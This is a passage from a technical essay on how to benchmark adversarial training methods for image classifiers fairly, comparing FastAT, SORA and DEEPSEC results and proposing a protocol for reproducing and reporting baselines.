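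The paper is inconsistent about which baseline is fair. According to the text, weight averaging and label smoothing apply to every method, so neither gives any method an advantage. But if every method used weight averaging, the two PGD-AT rows would describe the same training, and chance could hardly produce a 6.16-point gap between means with standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.15. The fast methods probably use weight averaging and the row labelled "PGD-AT" probably doesn't. If so, the PGD-AT row with weight averaging is the fair baseline, and the single-step methods come close to it on CIFAR-10 in less than half the time but don't surpass it.

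Averaging probably doesn't explain all 6.16 points. Gowal and colleagues gained 1.41 points from it on a larger network, so the plain row may differ in some other setting too.

Averaging and label smoothing may help some methods more than others, even if every method uses them. Rebuffi and colleagues similarly found that averaging helped much more with CutMix than with ordinary cropping.

### Do the rankings carry over to other datasets?

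Pan and Yao write that the relative rankings are "broadly preserved" across the three datasets, with some methods degrading more sharply on the harder ones. A rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, gives a way to check. Calculated from the published AutoAttack averages, it is 0.63 between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 0.84 between CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and 0.43 between CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. (The comparisons with Tiny ImageNet cover 20 rows, because one method is missing there.)

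A few methods cause most of the disagreement. NuAT is the best single-step method on CIFAR-10, with 50.10%, but the worst method overall on CIFAR-100, with 14.41%. Plain FGSM reaches 16.62% there. NuAT is also last on Tiny ImageNet. Leaving out NuAT raises the correlation between the two CIFAR datasets to 0.86. Leaving out both NuAT and ELLE, whose CIFAR-10 average includes a collapsed run, raises the correlation between CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet to 0.73.

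The claim holds reasonably well for most methods, especially at the top, where PGD-AT with averaging, LIET and FGSM-PGI finish in the first four on all three datasets. It fails for GAT, which falls from eighth of 21 on CIFAR-10 to 13th on CIFAR-100 and 18th of 20 on Tiny ImageNet. GAT's standard deviation is never above 0.15 points, so unstable training isn't the reason. On Tiny ImageNet it has 57.33% clean accuracy and 11.33% under AutoAttack, against 48.07% and 19.77% for PGD-AT with averaging. GAT may trade more robustness for clean accuracy on a dataset with 200 classes, and a different penalty coefficient might restore its ranking.

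There is better evidence that the coefficient matters for NuAT. Its training loss is

$$L(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\lVert f(x_{\text{adv}}) - f(x)\rVert_*$$

For a whole batch, the difference inside the bars is a matrix with one row per image and one column per class. Each entry is the change the attack made to one output. The nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure its size in independent directions. With 128 images in a batch, the matrix has at most 10 singular values on CIFAR-10 and at most 100 on CIFAR-100. For the same total squared change in the outputs, the largest possible penalty is therefore √10, or about 3.2, times greater on CIFAR-100. A value of λ that works on CIFAR-10 could be far too strong on CIFAR-100.

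*SORA*, a 2026 paper that introduces another fast method, reports this problem with NuAT. NuAT's creators generally use λ = 4, which works for about ten classes. Training collapsed with more classes, so *SORA* used λ = 1. On CIFAR-100, the retuned NuAT scored 22.19% with a ResNet-18 and had the highest AutoAttack average of the single-step methods.

The FastAT paper doesn't mention choosing λ separately for each dataset. Pan and Yao's project page describes one configuration file per method, which could hold a single value for all three datasets. If λ stayed at 4, NuAT's last place on CIFAR-100 is the result of a setting that doesn't fit the dataset. The ranking would then show how NuAT performs on a new dataset without retuning, but very little about how robust it can be there.

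The attack results also suggest that these NuAT networks mask gradients. In nearly every row of the benchmark, the constraint-relaxation attack leaves accuracy at most 0.2 points higher than AutoAttack does. For NuAT on CIFAR-100, it leaves 17.66% accuracy, over three points more than AutoAttack. The only other large gap in this direction is for ELLE on CIFAR-10. Of the two attacks, only AutoAttack has a gradient-free component.

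### SORA's reruns of eleven single-step methods

*SORA* retrains 11 existing single-step methods and compares them with its own on six datasets and four main architectures, usually with three seeds. All methods share the main training settings, but each uses the coefficients its creators recommended, with some adjusted for new datasets.

SORA itself chooses the attack's step size by checking how straight the loss is. Let $g$ be the gradient at an image, $p$ its sign (the direction of a one-step attack) and $g'$ the gradient at the attacked image. The ratio $v = p^{\top}g'/\lVert g\rVert_1$ equals 1 if the gradient hasn't changed, and it falls when the loss curves downward along the attack direction. The step size for the next batch is

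$$\alpha^* = \min\left(\alpha_{\max},\ \frac{0.02}{1-v}\right), \qquad \alpha_{\max} = \frac{16}{255}$$

where a running average of $v$ smooths out differences between batches, and the step is $\alpha_{\max}$ whenever $v$ is 1 or more. At $v = 0.5$, for example, the step is 0.04, or about 10/255. Each pixel value then moves by a random amount between zero and α*. Training needs $g'$ to update the weights anyway, so the check costs almost nothing.

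*SORA* and the FastAT Benchmark share nine fast methods. The next table shows eight of them and PGD-AT, all on a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack (mean ± standard deviation, in per cent).

| Method | CIFAR-10, FastAT | CIFAR-10, SORA | CIFAR-100, FastAT | CIFAR-100, SORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 46.46 ± 0.17 | 21.44 ± 0.23 | 22.93 ± 0.19 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 42.49 ± 0.05 | 25.37 ± 0.14 | 20.97 ± 0.17 |
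| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 43.96 ± 0.31 | 24.86 ± 0.46 | 21.81 ± 0.06 |
| ZeroGrad | 45.94 ± 2.19 | 42.61 ± 0.94 | 25.00 ± 0.14 | 20.96 ± 0.14 |
| FreeAT | 44.34 ± 0.17 | 42.10 ± 0.39 | 21.76 ± 0.25 | 19.47 ± 0.14 |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 18.60 ± 19.21 | 14.41 ± 3.29 | 22.19 ± 0.08 |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 40.33 ± 0.13 | 21.21 ± 2.37 | 19.69 ± 0.39 |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 14.15 ± 20.01 | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
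| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 16.62 ± 0.54 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

In the FastAT Benchmark, NuAT does very well on CIFAR-10 and fails on CIFAR-100, but in *SORA* it is unstable on CIFAR-10 and leads the single-step methods on CIFAR-100. Both papers used the same architecture and three runs. The different coefficient λ may explain the CIFAR-100 results, but *SORA* used the standard λ = 4 on CIFAR-10, so something else in the recipe must determine whether NuAT trains stably there. Even with λ retuned to 1, NuAT scored only 2.54% on CIFAR-100 with a wider network and 2.39% on Tiny ImageNet with a ResNet-18.

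PGD-AT's ranking also differs between the benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM beats it by 3.44 points in the FastAT Benchmark but trails it by 2.50 in *SORA*. *SORA* doesn't mention weight averaging for any method. In the FastAT Benchmark, N-FGSM trails the weight-averaged PGD-AT by 2.72 points. The two studies' results for N-FGSM are therefore fairly close when it is compared with a PGD-AT model trained under the same conditions, which is another reason to use the averaged row as the baseline.

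The 37-point difference for plain FGSM probably comes from the choice of checkpoint. Pan and Yao's rule selects a network from before the collapse, and *SORA*'s figure of 0.00% is what a network saved after the collapse would score. Someone training with FGSM will get a result close to Pan and Yao's if they monitor PGD accuracy during training, and close to *SORA*'s if they let the program finish.

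*SORA* claims that its method is the only fast one that consistently matches or surpasses the best across all settings. Its results support a narrower claim, that SORA avoids the collapses of many other fast methods but is usually slightly less robust than they are where they train well. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images on which many fast methods collapse, SORA scored 35.54% under AutoAttack with a PreActResNet-18, and N-FGSM scored 1.90%. However, PathMNIST was also used for limited tuning of SORA and the baselines. On TissueMNIST, another medical dataset, there was no further tuning, and N-FGSM was more robust than SORA on all four architectures, by 0.35 to 1.84 points. N-FGSM also led by 2.27 points on Tiny ImageNet with a wide residual network. SORA often had higher clean accuracy in the cases where N-FGSM was more robust.

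The PathMNIST results also show that a fixed recipe can work very badly for an established method. TRADES reached 48.28% with a PreActResNet-18, but with a ResNet-18 it scored 18.64% on clean images and under every attack, with no variation between runs. A network that gives every image the same label would score like this, because no attack can change its output and its robust accuracy therefore equals its clean accuracy. The 18.64% still ranked above eight of the 11 existing single-step methods. It is not evidence about TRADES as a method, but it would look like an ordinary poor result if a later paper copied only the AutoAttack column.

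At least one row in *SORA* contains an error. *SORA* reports that AAER, a variant of N-FGSM with an added penalty, has an average clean accuracy of 33.03% and an average AutoAttack accuracy of 43.96% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. A network can't classify more images correctly under attack than without one, so the two averages must come from different runs or checkpoints. The table above omits AAER for this reason.

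### DEEPSEC

Errors in a benchmark can do more damage than a single wrong result. *DEEPSEC* (Ling et al., 2019) is a platform for comparing attacks and defences under uniform conditions. According to its project page, *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, it implements 16 attacks and 13 defences. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, examined four of the attacks and one of the defences and found at least one significant flaw in each.

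The attacks were too weak:

| Attack | Success rate in DEEPSEC (%) | Success rate elsewhere (%) | Source of the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4 | 66 | Carlini's implementation, on the same model |
| JSMA | 76 | 95 | The CleverHans library |
| BIM | 75.6 | 100 | Earlier research |
| PGD | 82.4 | 100 | Earlier research |

Chance doesn't explain the FGSM figure. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's own version 16 times and got a mean of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so 66% is almost five standard deviations away. (The spread was still wide enough to make many of DEEPSEC's comparisons between attacks meaningless.)

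Carlini checked the PGD-AT defence. DEEPSEC trained it on a mixture of clean and perturbed images, on a smaller network than PGD-AT's creators recommend, and for 20 epochs instead of the 83 used for the original MNIST model. In DEEPSEC's results, a weaker form of adversarial training outperformed PGD-AT, contrary to earlier findings. A copied figure would have been better here because, even if it came from a different recipe or attack, it would have described PGD-AT as its creators trained it.

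DEEPSEC also caused problems by creating adversarial images on an undefended network and then trying the same images on every defence. In the GitHub discussion *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner*, Carlini (2019) compared this to inventing a computer that stores its bytes in an odd order. Existing malware would fail on the machine, but malware written for it would work as well as ever. The repository's owner replied that the paper states its assumption that the attacker is unaware of the defence, and that nobody can prove an adaptive attack is the best possible one. Both points are correct, but they don't justify the paper's broad statements that the defences are effective. Carlini reported that a speaker at another security conference had already quoted the paper as evidence that defences work when the attacker knows the whole model.

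The denominators of the success rates also varied. Against PGD-AT, DEEPSEC listed a 39% success rate for a one-step attack called LLC and 16.3% for ILLC, its stronger iterated version. The LLC rate covers only the 134 images, out of 1,000, that had fooled the undefended network, while the ILLC rate covers all 1,000. LLC therefore succeeded on about 52 images and ILLC on 163.

Carlini calls independent reimplementations extremely valuable but objects that the DEEPSEC researchers didn't compare theirs with the correct public versions that already existed. The FastAT paper doesn't report such a comparison for its 21 rows either. Its evaluation is far stronger than DEEPSEC's, and nothing suggests errors on the same scale, but a reader can't tell whether ELLE's run collapsed because of the method or because of this implementation. In *SORA*'s reruns on the same architecture, ELLE was one of the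 most stable methods.

### Original code and weights

Dong, Fu and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from DEEPSEC. For *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (2020), they downloaded the creators' code and trained weights, explicitly to prevent implementation errors, and ran 15 attacks on the resulting models. They also replaced the single robust accuracy with two curves, which show how accuracy falls as ε grows and as the attack gets more steps or queries.

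This approach avoids a badly trained PGD-AT, but each defence keeps the network its creators chose. On CIFAR-10, PGD-AT and TRADES both use WRN-34-10, DeepDefense uses a network with five convolutional layers, and another defence combines three ResNet-110 networks. The curves compare these specific models accurately, but if DeepDefense does worse than TRADES, its much smaller network could fully explain the gap. Dong and colleagues avoided DEEPSEC's implementation errors but kept the differences in architecture and recipe that DEEPSEC was meant to remove.

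### Three ideas of a fair comparison

The DEEPSEC dispute was partly about whether a fair comparison should train every defence with the same settings. In Carlini's 2019 GitHub issue *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect*, the repository's owner admitted to mixing clean and perturbed images by mistake but defended the small network and short training. The owner argued that all defences had the same architecture, epochs, batch size and optimiser, and that tuning each one to its best "could be unfair". Carlini answered that a large network is part of what the PGD-AT paper proposes, so a version without one isn't PGD-AT. Mądry, one of the method's creators, largely agreed with Carlini but accepted that comparing methods with a fixed architecture and number of steps can be valid if the other settings are tuned to fit.

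The owner also argued that adding clean images should do no harm, because they already lie within the allowed perturbations. Mądry replied that mixing them in makes models less robust overall, and the mixed training in the 2024 study of batch normalisation shows how much robustness this can lose.

The underlying dispute is about which settings belong to a method. If a method is only its loss function and attack, every other setting can be the same for all methods. The best argument for one recipe is that it stops researchers from quietly giving a favourite method more epochs or a better schedule. A common recipe suits someone who already has a training program and wants to know which method to put into it. The answer may not hold for another program, as NuAT's two sets of results show.

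Training each method with its published recipe treats the recipe as part of the method. This is the right choice for checking whether a published result can be reproduced, because a failure can't be blamed on bad tuning. It is less suited to ranking methods, because older recipes lack later improvements to training, so PGD-AT trained with its 2017 recipe would rank below almost every other method.

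Giving every method an equal tuning budget shows which does best when someone makes a reasonable effort with each. This is closest to what "better" means in most papers, and such a search could have found λ = 1 for NuAT. The compute needed is manageable on a small dataset. Based on the published times, training all 21 FastAT rows once on CIFAR-10 takes about 17 GPU-hours, so trying ten settings for each would take about 174, or a week on one GPU. The same search on Tiny ImageNet would take about 800 GPU-hours.

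Researchers still have to decide what counts as equal tuning. Ten trials cover the settings of a method with one coefficient much better than those of AAER, which has three. A budget in GPU-hours gives fast methods more trials, which seems reasonable because they are designed for speed. The search range matters too, as Ghiasi and colleagues' thoroughly tuned but weak PGD-AT baseline shows.

*SORA* objects that extensive tuning defeats the purpose of a fast method, and that a user might as well train with PGD. On CIFAR-10, LIET takes 2,605 seconds and PGD-AT with averaging takes 7,027, so three LIET runs take longer than one PGD-AT run. For a user with a new dataset and time for only one or two runs, a method that works with fixed settings is more useful than one with a slightly higher peak. The objection is weaker when PGD-AT also needs tuning, because each of its trials takes 2.7 times as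 long.

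## A protocol for reproducing baselines and reporting them

A paper that introduces a new method needs to first train each baseline with its published recipe, to test the published result, and then train all the methods with one common recipe, to rank them. If a baseline does badly under the common recipe, the recipe may not suit it, or the new paper's implementation may contain a mistake. Researchers can rule out a mistake only if the same code has already matched the published result.

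Before any training, researchers have to choose the attack and its software version, the rule for selecting checkpoints, the number of seeds, the tuning budget, and how far a retrained baseline may be from its published value. They can record these choices in a dated file in their public code. Otherwise, someone who sees a baseline come out two points low can decide afterwards that this is close enough.

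### Attacking the released weights

Before training anything, researchers download the baseline's original weights and attack them exactly as they will attack their own model. If RobustBench lists an AutoAttack figure for those weights, the new figure should nearly match it, because AutoAttack's randomness changes the result on only an image or two. A gap of more than about 0.1 points usually means an error in the new evaluation, such as a wrong pixel range, a different ε or batch-normalisation layers in the wrong mode.

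A different version of the attack software can also cause a gap. In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) describe CleverHans, a library of standard attacks whose developers raise the first part of the version number whenever a bug fix changes benchmark results. They advise researchers to report the version and all attack settings, and to compare results only when the first part of the version number matches.

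If the published figure comes from an older attack, researchers should also run that attack to confirm that they have the right weights. They should include only the figure from the new paper's attack in the comparison. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar rule for defences that later attacks have weakened. If a defence's original paper reported 99% accuracy and follow-up work reduced it to 80%, later papers should report 80%.

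### Retraining with the original recipe

Next, researchers train the baseline with its original settings, in the code that they will later use for the common recipe. The result will differ a little from the published one because the seeds differ. Suppose the published figure comes from one run, the new one is the mean of $n$ runs, and seeds shift the score with a standard deviation of σ. If both figures come from the same attack and the same test images, 95% of honest reproductions should land within

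$$T = 1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

of the published value. With σ = 0.39 points, the larger of the two spreads that Gowal and colleagues measured, the tolerance is 1.08 points for one run and 0.88 for three. Ten runs only reduce it to 0.80, since the published figure still comes from a single run.

The TRADES model that Pang and colleagues retrained with nearly the original settings would fail this test because it scored 51.85%, 1.23 points below the released model. A failure should prompt a search for remaining differences. One obvious difference here is that Pang and colleagues trained all their models for 110 epochs, while the original TRADES code stops after 76.

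Kanai and colleagues' reproduction of adversarial weight perturbation would pass. Their average was 0.57 points below the released model, which is within the tolerance for any number of runs. Their average is then a fairer baseline than the released model because it describes a typical run.

If the new test covers only some of the images, the tolerance has to be wider. Moulton, McCully and Hastings (2024), in *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis*, tried to rerun VeriGauge, a toolkit for certifying robustness, and compared five clean accuracies on MNIST with the published ones. The largest gap was between a published 35.87% and their own 28.00%, which they treat as a sign that the original study reproduces poorly. However, all five of their accuracies are whole percentages, which suggests that they tested about 100 images. The standard error would then be 4.8 points, making the 7.87-point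 gap only 1.6 standard errors. All five results would have been within a tolerance set for 100 images.

Moulton and colleagues had more trouble with the software than with the numbers. VeriGauge depended on TensorFlow 1, which isn't available for Python 3.8 or newer, and on graphics drivers that current hardware no longer supported. They eventually set up an older computer with the same kind of graphics card as the original study, but even then only 16 of the tests ran. They recommend containers, which package code with the exact versions of its libraries.

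### Moving to the common recipe

Once the baseline has passed, researchers can train it with the same recipe as the new method. Each method gets the same tuning budget, which the paper states as a number of settings or as GPU-hours, though neither measure is perfectly fair to every method. Researchers choose the best setting on validation images, then retrain with new seeds so that a lucky tuning run doesn't count towards the final score.

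The search for a baseline's best settings should include its original ones. If the tuned baseline still scores lower than it did with its original recipe, either the search was too narrow or the common recipe doesn't suit the baseline, and the new method should be compared with the higher score.

The tuning budget reported for a new method should include the runs its developers made while inventing it. Someone who tried 200 variants of a new method and then gave every method ten final trials has not tuned them equally. Few researchers could match 200 runs for every baseline, but they can at least report how many runs they made while developing their own method.

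### When a step fails

If the original weights have not been released, researchers have to retrain the model. They should test the retrained model first with the attack used for the published figure, and only then with their own. Otherwise, a stronger attack could make a successful reproduction look like a failure.

Working without the original code takes far more time. Carlini and colleagues mention an earlier study of defences from a 2018 conference, in which reimplementing the defences took five times as long as evaluating them. It's worth writing to the original authors before reimplementing anything. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) cites a study that covered 255 papers and reproduced 85% of results when the original authors helped and 4% when they didn't respond. As Pineau and colleagues note, authors who knew their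 results would hold up may have been more willing to help, so the help itself may explain only part of the difference.

Public code also seems to help, though the evidence is thin. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman et al., 2026) relies on an earlier study that reproduced six of seven papers with public code and data, but only five of 15 with public data alone. The samples are so small that the 95% intervals for these rates, about 49–97% and 15–58%, overlap.

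If a reimplementation stays outside the tolerance, nobody can tell whether the method or the new code is at fault. Its result can appear in the table beside the copied one, with a note, but not in the ranking.

If a retrained value falls below the tolerance but the released weights scored as expected, the evaluation is sound and the problem is in the training. When the original code exists, running it unchanged will show whether the new version has a mistake or the published recipe leaves something out. For TRADES, researchers should also run Square Attack to rule out gradient masking. If the gap remains, they should report both figures in the table, and the new method has to beat the higher one.

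Mistakes can also raise a baseline's score, such as picking the checkpoint on the test images, using the smaller ε of 0.031 or leaving weight averaging on. If the settings match the original, the higher value should be kept. The tolerance should apply in both directions, because authors who hope to beat a baseline are more likely to look for errors when its score is high than when it is low.

### Columns, labels and blocks

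A results table should give each row's source, architecture, training data, ε, attack, checkpoint rule, number of seeds and two accuracies. Rows from different sources belong in separate blocks. Authors can rank methods and print the best result in bold within a block, but not across blocks.

Here is a typical flawed table. All its methods and numbers are invented.

| Method (invented) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
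|---|---|---|
| New method | 85.4 | 55.4 |
| Method C | 84.9 | 54.2 |
| Method B | 85.6 | 53.8 |
| Method A | 84.7 | 52.9 |
| Baseline | 87.0 | 45.1 |

The paper would probably report that the new method outperforms all earlier ones by at least 1.2 points and the baseline by 10.3. The next table shows the same methods after the full procedure, again with invented numbers. "CIFAR-10" in the data column means the original training images only.

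| Source | Method (invented) | Network | Data | ε | Attack | Checkpoint chosen on | Seeds | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained here, common recipe | New method | WRN-34-10 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | Validation images | 3 | 85.2 | 54.9 ± 0.3 |
| Trained here, common recipe | Method A | WRN-34-10 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | Validation images | 3 | 85.0 | 54.6 ± 0.3 |
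| Trained here, common recipe | Baseline | WRN-34-10 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | Validation images | 3 | 86.3 | 52.8 ± 0.2 |
| | | | | | | | | | |
| Trained here, original recipe | Method A | WRN-34-10 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | None (last epoch) | 3 | 84.5 | 52.6 ± 0.3 |
| Trained here, original recipe | Baseline | WRN-34-10 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | None (last epoch) | 3 | 86.9 | 44.8 ± 0.2 |
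| | | | | | | | | | |
| Released weights, re-evaluated | Method B | WRN-34-20 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | Test images | 1 | 85.6 | 53.8 |
| Released weights, re-evaluated | Method A | WRN-34-10 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | None (last epoch) | 1 | 84.7 | 52.9 |
| Released weights, re-evaluated | Baseline | WRN-34-10 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | None (last epoch) | 1 | 87.0 | 45.1 |
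| | | | | | | | | | |
| Copied | Method C | WRN-34-10 | Not stated | 0.031 | PGD-20 | Not stated | 1 | 84.9 | 54.2 |

Method A rises from fourth place to a tie for first. When retrained with its original recipe, it scores within 0.3 points of the released model, so the reproduction is sound. Switching to the common recipe adds 2.0 points. The new method drops by 0.5 points because its earlier score came from a single run with a checkpoint chosen on the test images. The new method now leads Method A by 0.3 points, which is little more than one standard error, even counting only the variation between seeds.

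The new method's lead over the baseline shrinks from 10.3 points to 2.1, which is still well beyond chance. Its standing relative to Method B remains unknown because Method B has no training code and uses a network twice as wide. Method C drops out of the ranking because its figure comes from a weaker attack and a smaller ε. The authors can now claim an improvement over the baseline but not over Method A.

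### Old and new methods under old and new recipes

A common recipe can still favour the new method, because its developers usually chose the recipe. A factorial check tests for this by training both methods under both the old and new recipes. The procedure above already yields three of the four results, so only the new method with the old recipe needs extra runs.

Four AutoAttack accuracies from Pang and colleagues, in per cent, illustrate the arithmetic. PGD-AT is the old method and TRADES is the new one. Both use WRN-34-10, and the training recipes differ only in weight decay.

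| | Old recipe (2 × 10⁻⁴) | New recipe (5 × 10⁻⁴) | Gain from recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 48.72 | 52.19 | 3.47 |
| TRADES | 50.94 | 53.83 | 2.89 |
| Gain from method | 2.22 | 1.64 | |

The method adds (2.22 + 1.64) / 2 = 1.93 points on average, and the recipe adds (3.47 + 2.89) / 2 = 3.18. A paper that compared TRADES under the new recipe with PGD-AT under the old one would report the sum, 5.11 points, although the method contributes well under half of it. The opposite mistake, comparing PGD-AT under the new recipe with TRADES under the old one, would reverse the ranking and put PGD-AT ahead by 3.18 − 1.93 = 1.25 points.

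The method's gain is 0.58 points smaller under the new recipe. This difference, called the interaction, measures how much the method's advantage depends on the recipe. Each of the four figures comes from a single run. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.3 points, the standard error is 0.3 for the average method gain and 0.6 for the interaction. TRADES therefore has a clear advantage in this comparison, but the interaction could easily be due to chance. Detecting an interaction of 0.58 points would take about five seeds for each combination of method and recipe.

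If a new method leads under both recipes, the paper can claim an improvement that doesn't depend on which of the two is used. If the method leads only under its own recipe, the paper should present the method and recipe as a package.

### What existing checklists cover

In their evaluation checklist, Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to state a precise threat model, design attacks for the particular defence and describe every attack setting. Researchers should also check that doubling the number of attack steps doesn't find more adversarial examples. To make later checks easier, they should release their code, the exact weights they evaluated and a one-line script that classifies an image with the full defence.

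Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list mechanically, because some ineffective defences would satisfy every item, and PGD-AT, one of the strongest defences of the time, doesn't satisfy them all. The list also doesn't cover how to train or tune a baseline or how many seeds to use, which matters for comparison tables.

General machine-learning checklists fill part of this gap. In 2019 NeurIPS, a leading conference, required one with every submission, with questions about hyperparameters, data splits, error bars and code. In Pineau and colleagues' analysis, researchers answered that they had clearly defined their metrics and statistics for 87% of submissions, and that error bars didn't apply for 36%. Only about 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical, so many researchers must have considered error bars irrelevant to their experimental papers.

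### Evidence that practice has changed

Authors release more code than they used to. Fewer than half of accepted NeurIPS papers came with code in 2018, compared with 74.4% in 2019, when the conference began to expect it. Only 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful, however, and Pineau and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence that papers improved.

Coakley and colleagues looked for a longer-term effect of conference checklists and guidelines, using language models to check 56,800 papers from five conferences, published between 2014 and 2024, for seven kinds of documentation. The share of experimental papers with public code rose from 13% to 69%, but much of the rise came before the checklists. The yearly improvement was faster after a conference introduced its checklist or guideline in only 15 of the 35 combinations of conference and type of documentation.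 The clearest exception was the description of hardware, which improved faster at all five conferences.

This is fairly weak evidence against checklists. By 2024, 91% of experimental papers used public datasets, so that share had little room to keep rising. The study also counts code as public if there is a link to it, whether or not the code works. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), a study of a similar checklist for language research, also reports an initial improvement followed by stagnation, although 77% of the reviewers who responded found the checklist at least somewhat useful.

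Much of the code released with papers doesn't run. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, examined nearly 750 machine-learning papers from four security conferences. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) reports that, in their study, 40% of the papers came with code or other material, and 44% of that material ran. Having volunteer committees test submitted code brought no statistically significant improvement. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share of material that ran at 46% and adds that only 20% of the tested repositories produced the published results.

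A follow-up study gives little sign that robustness evaluations improved quickly. A year after Carlini and colleagues published their checklist, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) described new attacks on thirteen defences from leading conferences and showed that all thirteen were weaker than their authors had reported. This shows that expert reviewers were still accepting inadequate evaluations, but it can't be used to estimate what share of all defences would fail, because the researchers picked defences that illustrated different ideas.

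### Cost in GPU-hours

The usual objection to retraining baselines is the amount of compute it takes. In Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark, one run of PGD-AT with weight averaging took 7,027 seconds with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. At that speed, training ten methods with three seeds each would take about 59 GPU-hours. On Tiny ImageNet, where a run took 28,573 seconds, it would take about 238 GPU-hours.

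The full procedure needs more runs than that. Take a paper with one new method and three baselines, all as expensive as PGD-AT:

- retraining the baselines with their original recipes, three seeds each: 9 runs
- trying ten settings for each of the four methods: 40 runs
- training each method's best setting with three new seeds: 12 runs
- adding the missing cell of the factorial check for one baseline: 3 runs

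The 64 runs take about 125 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10, or just over five days on one GPU, plus the time for attacks. Tuning accounts for almost two thirds, so the obvious way to save time is to do less tuning.

Large models take far more compute. Training the 73.71% model from Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling study takes about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, according to the study's compute formula. A GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would need roughly 4,000 hours for one run, nearly 70 times as long as the whole ten-method comparison with a ResNet-18. Comparing ten methods at this scale, with three seeds each, would take around 120,000 GPU-hours, which few research groups could afford.

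At that scale, a sensible compromise is to follow the full procedure on a small network, then train the new method and its strongest baseline once each on the large one. The small runs support a claim about the method, and the large runs show whether its advantage appears to hold on the larger network. A single pair of runs can't establish a lead of a few tenths of a point.

Reproducing papers may be starting to take less labour. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) describes an event in July and August 2026 for testing papers from ICML, another leading conference, with AI coding agents. The organisers offered $20 of GPU credit to each of the first 750 participants who requested it. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge counted 266 papers, about 12%, as fully reproduced.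 By comparison, Olszewski and colleagues' study of nearly 750 papers took more than eight person-years.

Reproductions by agents still need careful checks. For 242 papers, independent teams at the event reached conflicting results, and missing material and small-scale tests limited many attempts. An agent's rerun is an easy way to find out whether code works, but it needs the same tolerance and attack checks as a human's before its figure goes into a table.

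### When copying is acceptable

Some researchers defend copied numbers as fairer than retrained ones. A method's creators know it best and want it to do well, whereas researchers proposing a new method benefit from a weak baseline. DEEPSEC's version of PGD-AT shows how badly an outsider can train someone else's method.

This is a good reason to keep the original result in the table and to require that a retrained baseline match it, but not to rank a new method against it. The authors did their best with the training techniques of their time, but those techniques left the original PGD-AT model about eight points below later versions under AutoAttack.

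Copying is acceptable in these cases:

- The comparison is between finished models, and all the figures come from one leaderboard with the same attack, ε and test images. Someone choosing a model to download doesn't need to know why it is robust.
- The figure gives background in its own block, and the paper draws no conclusion about the ranking from it.
- Retraining is impossible because the code or data are unavailable or the computation is too expensive. The paper should state the reason and list the known differences in the table.
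- The rows come from a controlled benchmark, and the new method uses the same code, settings and software versions. A paper that adds a method to Pan and Yao's benchmark could copy their results after rerunning one or two rows and landing within a tolerance set beforehand.

In all four cases, the authors should copy the lowest accuracy that anyone has found with a valid attack under the same threat model. They should cite both the source where they found the number and the paper that introduced the method, because the two often used different attacks.
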